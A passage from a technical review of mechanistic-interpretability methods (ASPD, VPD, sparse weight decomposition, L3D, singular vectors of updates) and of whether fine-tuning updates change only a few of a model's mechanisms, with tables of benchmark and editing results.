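Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2-small, an MLP matrix in Google's Gemma-2-2B and an attention-output matrix in Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They trained ASPD, VPD and a transcoder on two billion tokens for each matrix.

In the intruder test, a language model gets five snippets of text, four in which the same piece is active and one from a different piece. It has to pick the odd one out, so random guessing scores 0.20. A high score means the four snippets have something recognizable in common.

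For the editing test, Cao and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and picked one of its features as a target. They then subtracted from the weights the 1 to 50 pieces with the strongest estimated effect on that feature. The localization score is the change in the target feature divided by the total change in all features. As a control, they removed the same number of random pieces and divided the score for the selected pieces by the score for the random ones.

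| Model and method | Intruder score | Localization score | Ratio to random pieces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2-small, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.040 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2-small, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.049 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2-small, VPD | 0.37 | 0.017 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ASPD | 0.62 | 0.013 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, transcoder | 0.29 | 0.012 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, VPD | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ASPD | 0.57 | 0.053 | 6.7 |
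| Qwen-3-8B, transcoder | 0.60 | 0.050 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, VPD | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.9 |

VPD's intruder score on Gemma was exactly at chance. Its pieces were also redundant. For an average pair, 44% of the kinds of token that activated either piece activated both, compared with 3% for ASPD.

The ratios make the editing results look more impressive than they are. On Qwen, ASPD's ratio is more than seven times VPD's, but its localization score is only 2.7 times as high. The rest of the difference comes from ASPD's lower control score. Dividing the localization scores by the ratios suggests that random pieces score about 0.008 for ASPD and 0.022 for VPD. A lower control score also explains why ASPD's ratio on Qwen is so much higher than the transcoder's, although their localization scores are nearly equal.

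The scores are also low. The autoencoder has about 32 active features at each token, so an edit that changed all of them equally would score about 0.03. ASPD scored 0.053 on Qwen, so about 95% of the change fell on features other than the target.

The test also measures only the output of the edited matrix, and only on tokens where the target feature is active. An edit that damaged the model's predictions on unrelated text could still score well. A test like this would probably have missed the damage to French in the German trial.

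### How fair the comparison with VPD is

Bushnaq and colleagues advise retuning several settings when applying VPD to a new model, especially the strength of the importance penalty and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary. Cao and colleagues used the same three values for all their models. They also gave the GPT-2 matrix 24,576 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues used 9,728 across all six matrices of a layer with the same dimensions, and they recommend staying within about a factor of two of the number needed. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD for more than six times as long.

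To help VPD, Cao and colleagues adjusted the penalty automatically during training so that about 32 subcomponents would be active at a time, but the intruder score on Qwen was still only 0.20. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, almost as high as the transcoder's, but it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Training VPD on the matrix's own output as well, with the same threshold, raised these scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, still well below ASPD. A badly chosen penalty is therefore unlikely to fully explain VPD's low scores, but these checks don't rule out the learning rates or the number of subcomponents.

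A second group had trouble with VPD. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, used it to replace one MLP matrix in GPT-2-small. After training on 1.6 billion tokens, the model's loss was still too high for a fair comparison with their other methods. When they trained VPD's pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's, 4.2 million tokens were enough.

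This supports the view that the final output is a poor training signal for a single matrix. However, Yan and colleagues measured the loss using the importances as masks, and VPD leaves that loss out of training because a low value can be misleading. A low error in ASPD could be misleading for the same reason, since its switches are also masks and are the only ones it trains with.

The two comparisons show that VPD doesn't work well on single matrices of larger models without more tuning. They don't show how well it would work on a whole larger model if people who know the method well tuned it. The VPD paper doesn't test the developers' optimism either, because its language model has only four layers. Running ASPD on that model would make the comparison fairer, because Bushnaq and colleagues had already tuned VPD for it and found VPD's pieces about as interpretable as those of transcoders.

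### What happens without the sum

ASPD's pieces need not sum to the weights, which matters more for a localization test. In the earlier example of a matrix that copies any input in a plane, switching on only the one of 20 narrow pieces that matches the input gives exactly the right output, but the pieces sum to ten times the matrix. ASPD's losses allow this, unlike VPD's. Cao and colleagues do not report how close the sum of their pieces is to the weights.

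Suppose fine-tuning makes this matrix 10% stronger. With the switches, the update looks like a 10% increase in every piece. Without them, the pieces add up to ten times the matrix, so the same update is a 1% increase in every piece. The second description is correct for the weights, since the model has no switches, but it no longer matches what each piece does when it is on. In both descriptions, 20 pieces change, although the matrix has rank two and arguably does only one job.

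Removing a piece causes a similar problem. If we subtract the piece for one direction from the matrix, the output for that direction disappears, as intended. But an input 18 degrees away, which has its own piece, also loses about 90% of its output's squared norm. Such side effects may partly explain ASPD's low localization scores, though nobody has tested this.

A researcher could still use ASPD's read and write vectors as a list of directions, fit an update with them, and run the keep-only and remove-only tests, which don't need the switches. High recovery would show that a few directions are enough. It would be harder to say that a few *mechanisms* had changed, because a coefficient of −1 in VPD removes a subcomponent that is part of the weights, while with ASPD the weights may never have contained that piece at that strength.

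A switched piece can even act as an entry in a lookup table. For any single input x, a piece with V = x/‖x‖² and U = Wx reproduces the matrix's output exactly. The input to GPT-2's first MLP layer depends heavily on the current token, so one piece per common token could reproduce much of the matrix's output, and 24,576 pieces would cover almost half of the model's 50,257-token vocabulary. Such pieces could also do very well on the intruder test without revealing how the matrix computes anything. There is no evidence that ASPD did this, but its high intruder score on GPT-2 doesn't rule it out.

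### Why ASPD leaves the two losses out

Cao and colleagues dropped the two requirements after testing them on the transcoder and on a version of VPD, but not on ASPD. Requiring the transcoder's pieces to sum to the weights lowered its intruder score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36 but hardly changed its editing ratio (2.5 without the requirement, 2.6 with it). On GPT-2, the intruder score fell only from 0.54 to 0.45.

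Requiring the output to stay correct when inactive pieces were randomly removed lowered the intruder scores much further, to between 0.18 and 0.24 on the three models, which is about chance. Perhaps a transcoder is just hard to train with this loss. Or the interpretable pieces may have given the right output only because the others were switched off, as in the example of the 20 narrow pieces. The intruder scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

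The transcoder trained to sum to the weights may be more useful than ASPD for studying fine-tuning. Its Qwen pieces are less interpretable, though still well above chance, but an update's coefficients would be easier to interpret. Someone would first have to check how closely the pieces sum to the weights.

Cao and colleagues still think that training pieces to survive removal has value, because it encourages pieces that people can edit independently and prevents feature splitting. They leave adapting this training loss to ASPD and comparing the mechanisms of base and fine-tuned models for future work.

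### A known circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also jointly decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2-small into 442,368 pieces. They tested the pieces on a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In the circuit, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to make the model less likely to predict "John" again.

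ASPD found pieces that match several of these steps. In one head, a piece responds to repeated names and feeds pieces in a later head that respond more strongly to a name's second occurrence. There, one query piece and one key piece help direct attention to the second "John". When Cao and colleagues subtracted these two pieces from the original weights, much of this attention disappeared. This is better evidence than the intruder test that the model uses these pieces, because the edit changed the model's weights and affected a step that other researchers had already identified.

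The decomposition also found many pieces for "a token that follows a name", only a few of which mattered for this prompt. Cao and colleagues suspect feature splitting, but say the pieces might have more specific roles that are still unknown. If splitting is the cause, an update to one mechanism could appear as a change to dozens of pieces. VPD avoided this problem in the 67-million-parameter model, probably because of the removal requirement.

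### Sparse weight decomposition

Sparse weight decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, makes nearly the opposite tradeoff. Its pieces approximately sum to the weights without any switches, but its training does not encourage the model to use only a few of them at a time.

SWD approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. This product is a sum of rank-one units, each of which reads from only some of the inputs and writes to only some of the outputs. In GPT-2-small, an MLP output matrix has 3,072 inputs, 768 outputs and about 2.4 million weights, and SWD splits it into 768 units. At a sparsity of 0.5, the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, so an average unit connects to 1,536 inputs and outputs in total, compared with 3,840 for a dense unit.

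The fitting procedure adjusts A and B in turn to reproduce the matrix's output on sample text, keeping only a fixed number of nonzero entries. For the GPT-2 matrix, fitting on 16,384 tokens was enough to keep the increase in the model's loss below 0.001. For one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, 2,048 tokens were enough to leave the loss practically unchanged. Yan and colleagues trained transcoders on the same matrix for comparison, using at least 67 million tokens.

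A zero-data variant uses no text and makes AB as close as possible to W. At a sparsity of 0.75, the norm of its error is 36.6% of the norm of W, compared with 41.5% for the version fitted to text. But the version fitted to text predicts better, because it puts more of its error in directions the model rarely uses. Yan and colleagues suggest applying the zero-data variant at every step of training to watch circuits develop. In principle, one could do the same during fine-tuning.

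### Circuits made of sparse units

To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, such as choosing the right pronoun. They then keep the top units and replace each remaining unit's activation with its average. If the model still does the task, the top units are sufficient. In a second test, they replace the top units' activations instead, and the drop in performance shows how necessary those units are.

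At the same level of performance, SWD needed fewer connections than transcoders or VPD's pieces, both in GPT-2 and in the Qwen3.5-27B matrix. Part of this advantage comes from counting connections rather than units. In the GPT-2 matrix, a dense unit has 2.5 times as many connections as an average SWD unit at a sparsity of 0.5, so SWD would need fewer connections even if both methods used the same number of units. Yan and colleagues report that SWD also needed fewer units, which the sparse connections alone can't explain.

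The sufficiency test is weak when only one matrix has units to remove. If the rest of a 27-billion-parameter model can do most of a task without that matrix, a few of its units will look sufficient regardless of what they do. The necessity test avoids this problem, and so does replacing many matrices at once. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2-small. These contain the same weights as Cao and colleagues' 72 matrices, because GPT-2 stores queries, keys and values together. The errors accumulated, and the loss rose to 3.90. Training the nonzero values on another 16.4 million tokens reduced it to 3.44, and the circuits then worked on all four tasks.

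In a sense, this fine-tunes a whole model through its pieces, but its purpose was to repair the decomposition's errors. All 26.8 million nonzero values could change, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning affects only a few units.

Yan and colleagues also edited GPT-2 through a single unit, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did with the emoticon subcomponent. They kept the unit's read vector and wrote a new output that favored "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The strongest edit raised the odds of "down" relative to "left" by about 24% and barely affected seven unrelated prompts. A rank-four LoRA and an edit through a randomly chosen unit both had more side effects for a similar gain. But an edit that needs no decomposition, because it uses the prompt's own activation as its read vector, did better than all of them.

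### Whether sparse units are mechanisms

VPD looks for pieces that the model needs on only some inputs. An SWD unit contributes whenever the input overlaps with its read vector, which may be at almost every position, so SWD's units are not mechanisms in VPD's sense. Yan and colleagues did find recognizable themes in six units they examined closely, and four of the units related to numbers or measurements, but the six had been chosen for their effect on a number-comparison task.

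In their standard setting, Yan and colleagues also use only as many units as the smaller dimension of the matrix. The method would allow more, but with this number it can't assign a separate unit to each of three features in a plane, as SPD and VPD can. Its units are also sparse in individual coordinates, which are poor guides to function. A unit with few connections is easier to draw in a diagram, but it may still serve several unrelated functions.

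Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units are not unique and can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the chosen sparsity. Factoring the base and tuned models separately would therefore be unreliable. The approximation error could also hide the update, since at a sparsity of 0.75 it is 37% to 42% of the weights' norm, probably much larger than a typical fine-tuning update.

It would be better to factor the base model once and fit the update with those units. If the 768 units of the GPT-2 matrix can change only in strength, the fit can cover only 0.03% of the dimensions of a possible update. If all their nonzero values can change, the fit has about 1.2 million adjustable numbers for 2.4 million weights, so a good fit would be weak evidence that only a few mechanisms changed. As with VPD, the test would have to limit how many units may change.

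### What each method covers

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones. The shares for GPT-2 and Qwen are approximate and follow from the models' dimensions.

| Method | Largest model | Share decomposed | Sum to the weights | Removal tests | Use on an ordinary fine-tuning update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Toy networks, up to 100,000 weights | All the main weight matrices | Yes, approximately | Top components kept; random removal checked afterward | None |
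| SPD | GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | Some matrices, using two sentences | Yes, approximately | Random, during training | None; hand edits of two facts |
| VPD | Four-layer model, 67 million | 42% | Yes, with a small residual component | Random and adversarial, during training | None; a hand edit and training of chosen strengths |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix, 0.2% (68% of GPT-2-small) | Not required | Chosen pieces removed after training | None; left to future work |
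| SWD | Qwen3.5-27B | One matrix, under 1% (68% of GPT-2-small) | Approximately | Units replaced by their averages after fitting | None; retraining only to repair errors |

The largest models in the table are therefore a poor guide to which models allow a localization test. Some updates, such as those from RL, change nearly every matrix, and decomposing only one matrix would miss almost all of such an update. ASPD and SWD have covered all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2-small, which has less than twice as many parameters as VPD's model.

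ASPD could probably cover more of a large model, since it can train on each matrix separately. This would take a lot of compute, because the read and write vectors for the Qwen matrix alone contain about 300 million numbers, 18 times as many as the matrix itself. A researcher could reduce this by first using keep-only tests on whole matrices to find the ones whose updates matter most for the fine-tuned behavior, then decomposing only those.

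## Dividing the same update in other ways

Much of the compute needed to decompose a large model goes into learning pieces for the whole network, although the question is only about the update. Researchers can describe an update with less compute by splitting it into singular vectors, tracing it back to the gradients of single examples, or comparing the circuits that a task uses before and after fine-tuning. If one of these methods could show that fine-tuning changes only a few mechanisms, nobody would need to learn the pieces.

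### Singular vectors of the update

Singular value decomposition writes an update as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the read vectors v are at right angles to one another, the write vectors u are too, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. A standard algorithm computes all this from ΔW, with no training, no data and no settings to tune. The pieces sum exactly to the update. If the singular values all differ, the pieces are also unique, whereas VPD's pieces from different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.28.

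However, the singular value decomposition orders its pieces by size and does not take function into account. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, suppose fine-tuning strengthens the first two mechanisms by 0.1 each. The singular values of this update are 0.15 and 0.05. The larger piece mixes the two features that changed, and the smaller one lies along the third feature, whose mechanism did not change. A fit with the three subcomponents correctly gives changes of 0.1, 0.1 and 0. If fine-tuning strengthens all three mechanisms equally, the two singular values are equal, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane give a valid decomposition.

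### Readable directions in CLIP

Singular vectors could still be useful if training happened to change the weights along meaningful directions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, looked for such directions in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, where an image lies close to its description. For each attention head, they multiplied the value and output matrices. The product determines what the head writes when it attends to part of an image. They split this matrix into singular vectors and described each write vector as a sum of a few concepts from a dictionary. The concepts for one vector in the last layer included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

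They then fine-tuned CLIP to recognize flowers, pets or birds, and described the singular vectors of ΔW in the same way. A language model rated most of these vectors as matching the topic of the fine-tuning. The flower update, for example, had directions for "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". The singular vectors of the heads' full matrices hardly changed. Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights features the model already has.

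This is close to the localization claim, but stable singular vectors are weak evidence for it. Liao and colleagues found that in a CLIP model fine-tuned on financial charts, the update to the same kind of matrix was only about 1% as large as the matrix. An update that small can hardly rotate a matrix's leading singular vectors, whether it reweights old features or adds new ones.

The concepts that match an update also depend on the text used in training. Liao and colleagues taught CLIP to recognize 13 patterns in synthetic charts by moving its image embeddings towards fixed captions. Afterward, 41 of the 96 heads they examined had a leading update direction that matched a financial concept, using a threshold that only about one in 1,000 random directions would pass. When they repeated the training with generic captions for the same images, the training loss still fell from 0.527 to 0.037,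 but no head had a financial direction. This is expected because the gradient's error signal depends on the captions. A readable direction therefore partly reflects the training targets, and may not correspond to a mechanism the model uses to recognize the images.

### Keeping and removing parts of the CLIP updates

Liao and colleagues ran keep-only and remove-only tests to find out which parts of an update matter. They used five CLIP models in which they had fine-tuned only the last six blocks of the image network. They divided the update by type of weight, such as the value and output (VO) weights of the attention heads and the weights of the MLPs. The table shows the results as shares of the gain in accuracy. The drops in accuracy from removal are calculated from the accuracies they report.

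| Task | Accuracy before and after | Recovered by VO alone | Lost without VO | Recovered by MLP alone | Lost without MLP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial charts | 14% → 98% | 81% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Satellite images | 47% → 98% | 87% | 2% | 96% | 5% |
| Flowers | 79% → 99% | 55% | 7% | 86% | 24% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 70% → 97% | 44% | 11% | 81% | 45% |
| Aircraft | 31% → 74% | 43% | 14% | 68% | 29% |

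The results of the two tests differ most on the charts, where the MLP update is almost enough without the VO update. On aircraft, the hardest task, neither update is enough on its own, and removing either one hurts performance.

The disagreement arises partly because the chart task is easy for the tuned model. Liao and colleagues also measured the margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class. Removing the VO update from the chart model lowered the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1. The update had therefore been contributing, but the margin on most charts was large enough that the model still answered correctly without the update. Cross-entropy loss did not reveal the effect either. A remove-only test is more informative on a task that is still difficult for the tuned model.

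As a control, Liao and colleagues kept a random sixth of the updated weights in each layer, the same number as in the VO update. Ten random choices recovered between 26% and 61% of the improvement in loss, depending on the task, while the VO weights recovered between 48% and 82%. On every task, the VO weights recovered more than any random choice did, by 19 to 29 percentage points.

The random choices did well for such a small part of the update, and on any one task they differed from one another by at most 0.3 points. This is probably because each choice contained about two million weights per layer in the larger model. Keeping a random sixth of so many entries should work much like shrinking the whole update to a sixth of its size, because the random errors mostly average out. If so, a weak copy of the whole update can recover more than half of the improvement, and a chosen set of pieces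 might do well in a localization test only because it contains such a copy. Researchers could check this by comparing the chosen part with the whole update shrunk to the same norm.

Liao and colleagues also tested the readable singular directions by stopping the heads from writing along them in the models that kept only the VO update. Recovery fell by 8 to 74 percentage points more than when they blocked the same number of random directions. Only the satellite model met their criterion of losing at least half of its recovery.

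But this edit removes everything that a head writes along a direction, including what it wrote before fine-tuning. In the chart model, this total was on average 28 times as large as the part that came from the update, so some of the damage may come from losing the original weights' contribution. If a direction labeled with one chart pattern belonged to a mechanism for that pattern, removing it should also hurt recognition of that pattern more than recognition of the others. Liao and colleagues tested this for six patterns in the fully tuned chart model and did not find it for any of them.

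Singular vectors therefore meet the purely arithmetic requirements. They reproduce the update exactly and give the same answer each time, and for an ordinary matrix we can keep or remove any of them. Keeping a single piece is harder for a head's combined VO matrix, because the model stores it as two factors, and the base matrix plus that piece may have a higher rank than those factors allow. But singular vectors do not identify the base model's mechanisms, so we cannot infer how many of those mechanisms changed from the number of large singular values.

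### What the largest directions leave out

*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a keep-only test can easily confuse. It studies preference tuning, which trains a language model to favor one answer over another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained two rank-64 LoRAs from the same base model, one with an emphasis on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other on tasks that require several steps. They then split the update to each matrix into its 16 largest singular directions and the remaining 48.

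The 16 largest directions accounted for most of the change in behavior, and the model with only the other 48 stayed close to the base model. When the researchers combined the large directions from one run with the small ones from the other, the resulting model behaved like the one from the run that had supplied the large directions. But when they retrained the models and kept only the 16 largest directions after every step, the models did much worse than with ordinary training, especially on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

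Directions that are enough to reproduce a finished update may therefore not be enough to learn it. Even if a keep-only test shows that a small part of an update explains the final behavior, training may have needed more than that part.

The large directions may dominate only because they are larger. One could test this by scaling up the other 48 to the same norm. Sixteen directions in every attention and MLP matrix also add up to many across a whole model. In a reference run on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the update, ended at about 42 out of a possible 64. The update was spread over many directions, even though some were clearly larger than others.

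### Directions from gradients

Singular vectors describe the total change after training. L3D, the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, instead starts with the gradients of single examples. It looks for a set of directions in the space of all weights, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one example's gradient.

This is closer to what an update is. In plain gradient descent, the update is

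ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where g₁ to g_T are the gradients at successive steps and η is the learning rate. If every gradient is a combination of known directions, so is the update. VPD's subcomponents come from the weights themselves, and training need not change the weights along them.

For each input, L3D uses the output for another, randomly chosen input as a reference, because comparing an output with itself would give a gradient of zero. It then computes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. A first matrix turns this gradient into a short list of numbers, one for each direction. L3D keeps only the largest numbers in a batch, perhaps the top 10%, and a second matrix turns them back into a gradient. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error. The columns of the second matrix are the directions, which L3D restricts to low rank because learning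 full-rank directions would take an extremely large amount of computation.

On the toy network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five directions, each containing the weights that encode and decode one feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, mainly because of interference when an input contained several features. Moving the network's weights along one direction mostly changed the output for the matching feature, with small effects on overlapping features. The paper also tests three harder toy networks, including one whose circuits share weights. Its largest tests are on a real transformer and a convolutional network, and it calls these results preliminary. It suggests fine-tuning a model through selected directions but does not try it.

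The choice of reference outputs could also matter for fine-tuning. In the earlier matrix, one mechanism reads and writes f₁ and the other reads and writes f₂. If every input is either f₁ or f₂, every output is too, so each nonzero gradient is a direction for turning one of these outputs into the other, and none is a direction that only strengthens a mechanism. L3D would find two directions, and an update that strengthened the f₁ mechanism by 10% would have only half of its squared norm in the space they span. Including inputs with neither feature would solve the problem here, but in a language model it would be harder to know which references are missing.

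One could fit an update with L3D's directions, then run the keep-only and remove-only tests. L3D learns its directions from gradients, so they might capture a real update better than changes in the strength of VPD's subcomponents do. However, gradients change as the weights move, and optimizers such as AdamW rescale them. L3D's directions also do not sum to the network's weights, and L3D may return any of them with its sign reversed, so a coefficient of 0.1 doesn't mean that a mechanism became 10% stronger. Even if each example needs only three directions, an update that adds up thousands of examples may need all of them.

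### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections in a network that can still perform a task. *Navigating by Old Maps* tracks circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each component is a whole matrix, either the query, key, value or output matrix of an attention head or one of the matrices of an MLP. The researchers measure a connection's effect by replacing the activation it carries with one from a different input and seeing how much the output changes. Circuit distance is the sum of the changes in these effects between two versions of the model.

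The circuits moved on every task. In Mistral-7B, on a task that requires copying a repeated pattern, the distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs, on the paper's normalized scale. On a task that requires recalling facts, it was 1.20 for attention and 0.41 for MLPs. The circuits moved even when fine-tuning didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral only on examples that it already answered correctly, the attention distance on three tasks was between 0.80 and 1.06, about the same as with the full datasets, and accuracy fell slightly.

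The researchers then asked whether the base model's circuit is a good guide to which components to train. They trained 800 components from its arithmetic circuit and froze everything else. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training components from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model worked better than any of these. When they increased the number of components taken from the base model's circuit, results were best at 3,000 to 3,500, or nearly 80% of all the components.

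The paper argues that earlier successes with this approach came mostly from tasks about factual knowledge, which depend on MLPs and change less. In its own test of removing hazardous biology knowledge from a model, choosing components by circuit led to slightly more forgetting than choosing them at random (scores of 0.736 and 0.716).

### Whether moving circuits rule out pieces fitted before tuning

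A task's circuit can change a lot during fine-tuning even if the update changed only one mechanism, because a change to one early mechanism can bring unchanged later ones into use. The circuit results measure which components matter for a task, while the localization claim is about which mechanisms changed. A large circuit distance therefore does not establish that pieces of the base model are the wrong units for describing the update.

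The opposite can also happen, because the components are so large. VPD found an average of about 415 alive subcomponents per matrix in the 67-million-parameter model (although its attention matrices each cover all the heads in a layer). Fine-tuning could change hundreds of subcomponents in an MLP matrix while the matrix's connections to other matrices mattered exactly as much as before, and a circuit over whole matrices would not show the change. A researcher also could not use such a circuit to write an update as a sum of mechanisms. At most, they could keep or remove the update to each matrix, as Liao and colleagues did with larger groups of weights.

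Some of the change in the circuits may also be noise. The researchers compared circuits extracted from two random fifths of a task's examples, using the same weights. In Mistral's attention components, the rank correlation between the two circuits was often 0.45 to 0.85 after fine-tuning. If a circuit depends this much on the choice of examples, small differences between the circuits before and after tuning are hard to interpret.

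The results are a stronger objection to choosing the pieces in advance. Bushnaq's German experiment changed only subcomponents that he had selected from the base model. For a skill the model has yet to learn, such a selection could leave out pieces that training would otherwise use. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, three of the same researchers try to predict the right components with a brief trial run on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They measure how this update changes each component's importance, then extrapolate to a full fine-tuning run.

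A localization test does not need such a prediction, because it fits all the base model's pieces to the finished update, including those previously unrelated to the task. So the fit can still succeed if the circuit moved because training used other existing mechanisms, but not if training built a new one. Circuit distance could be equally large in both cases.
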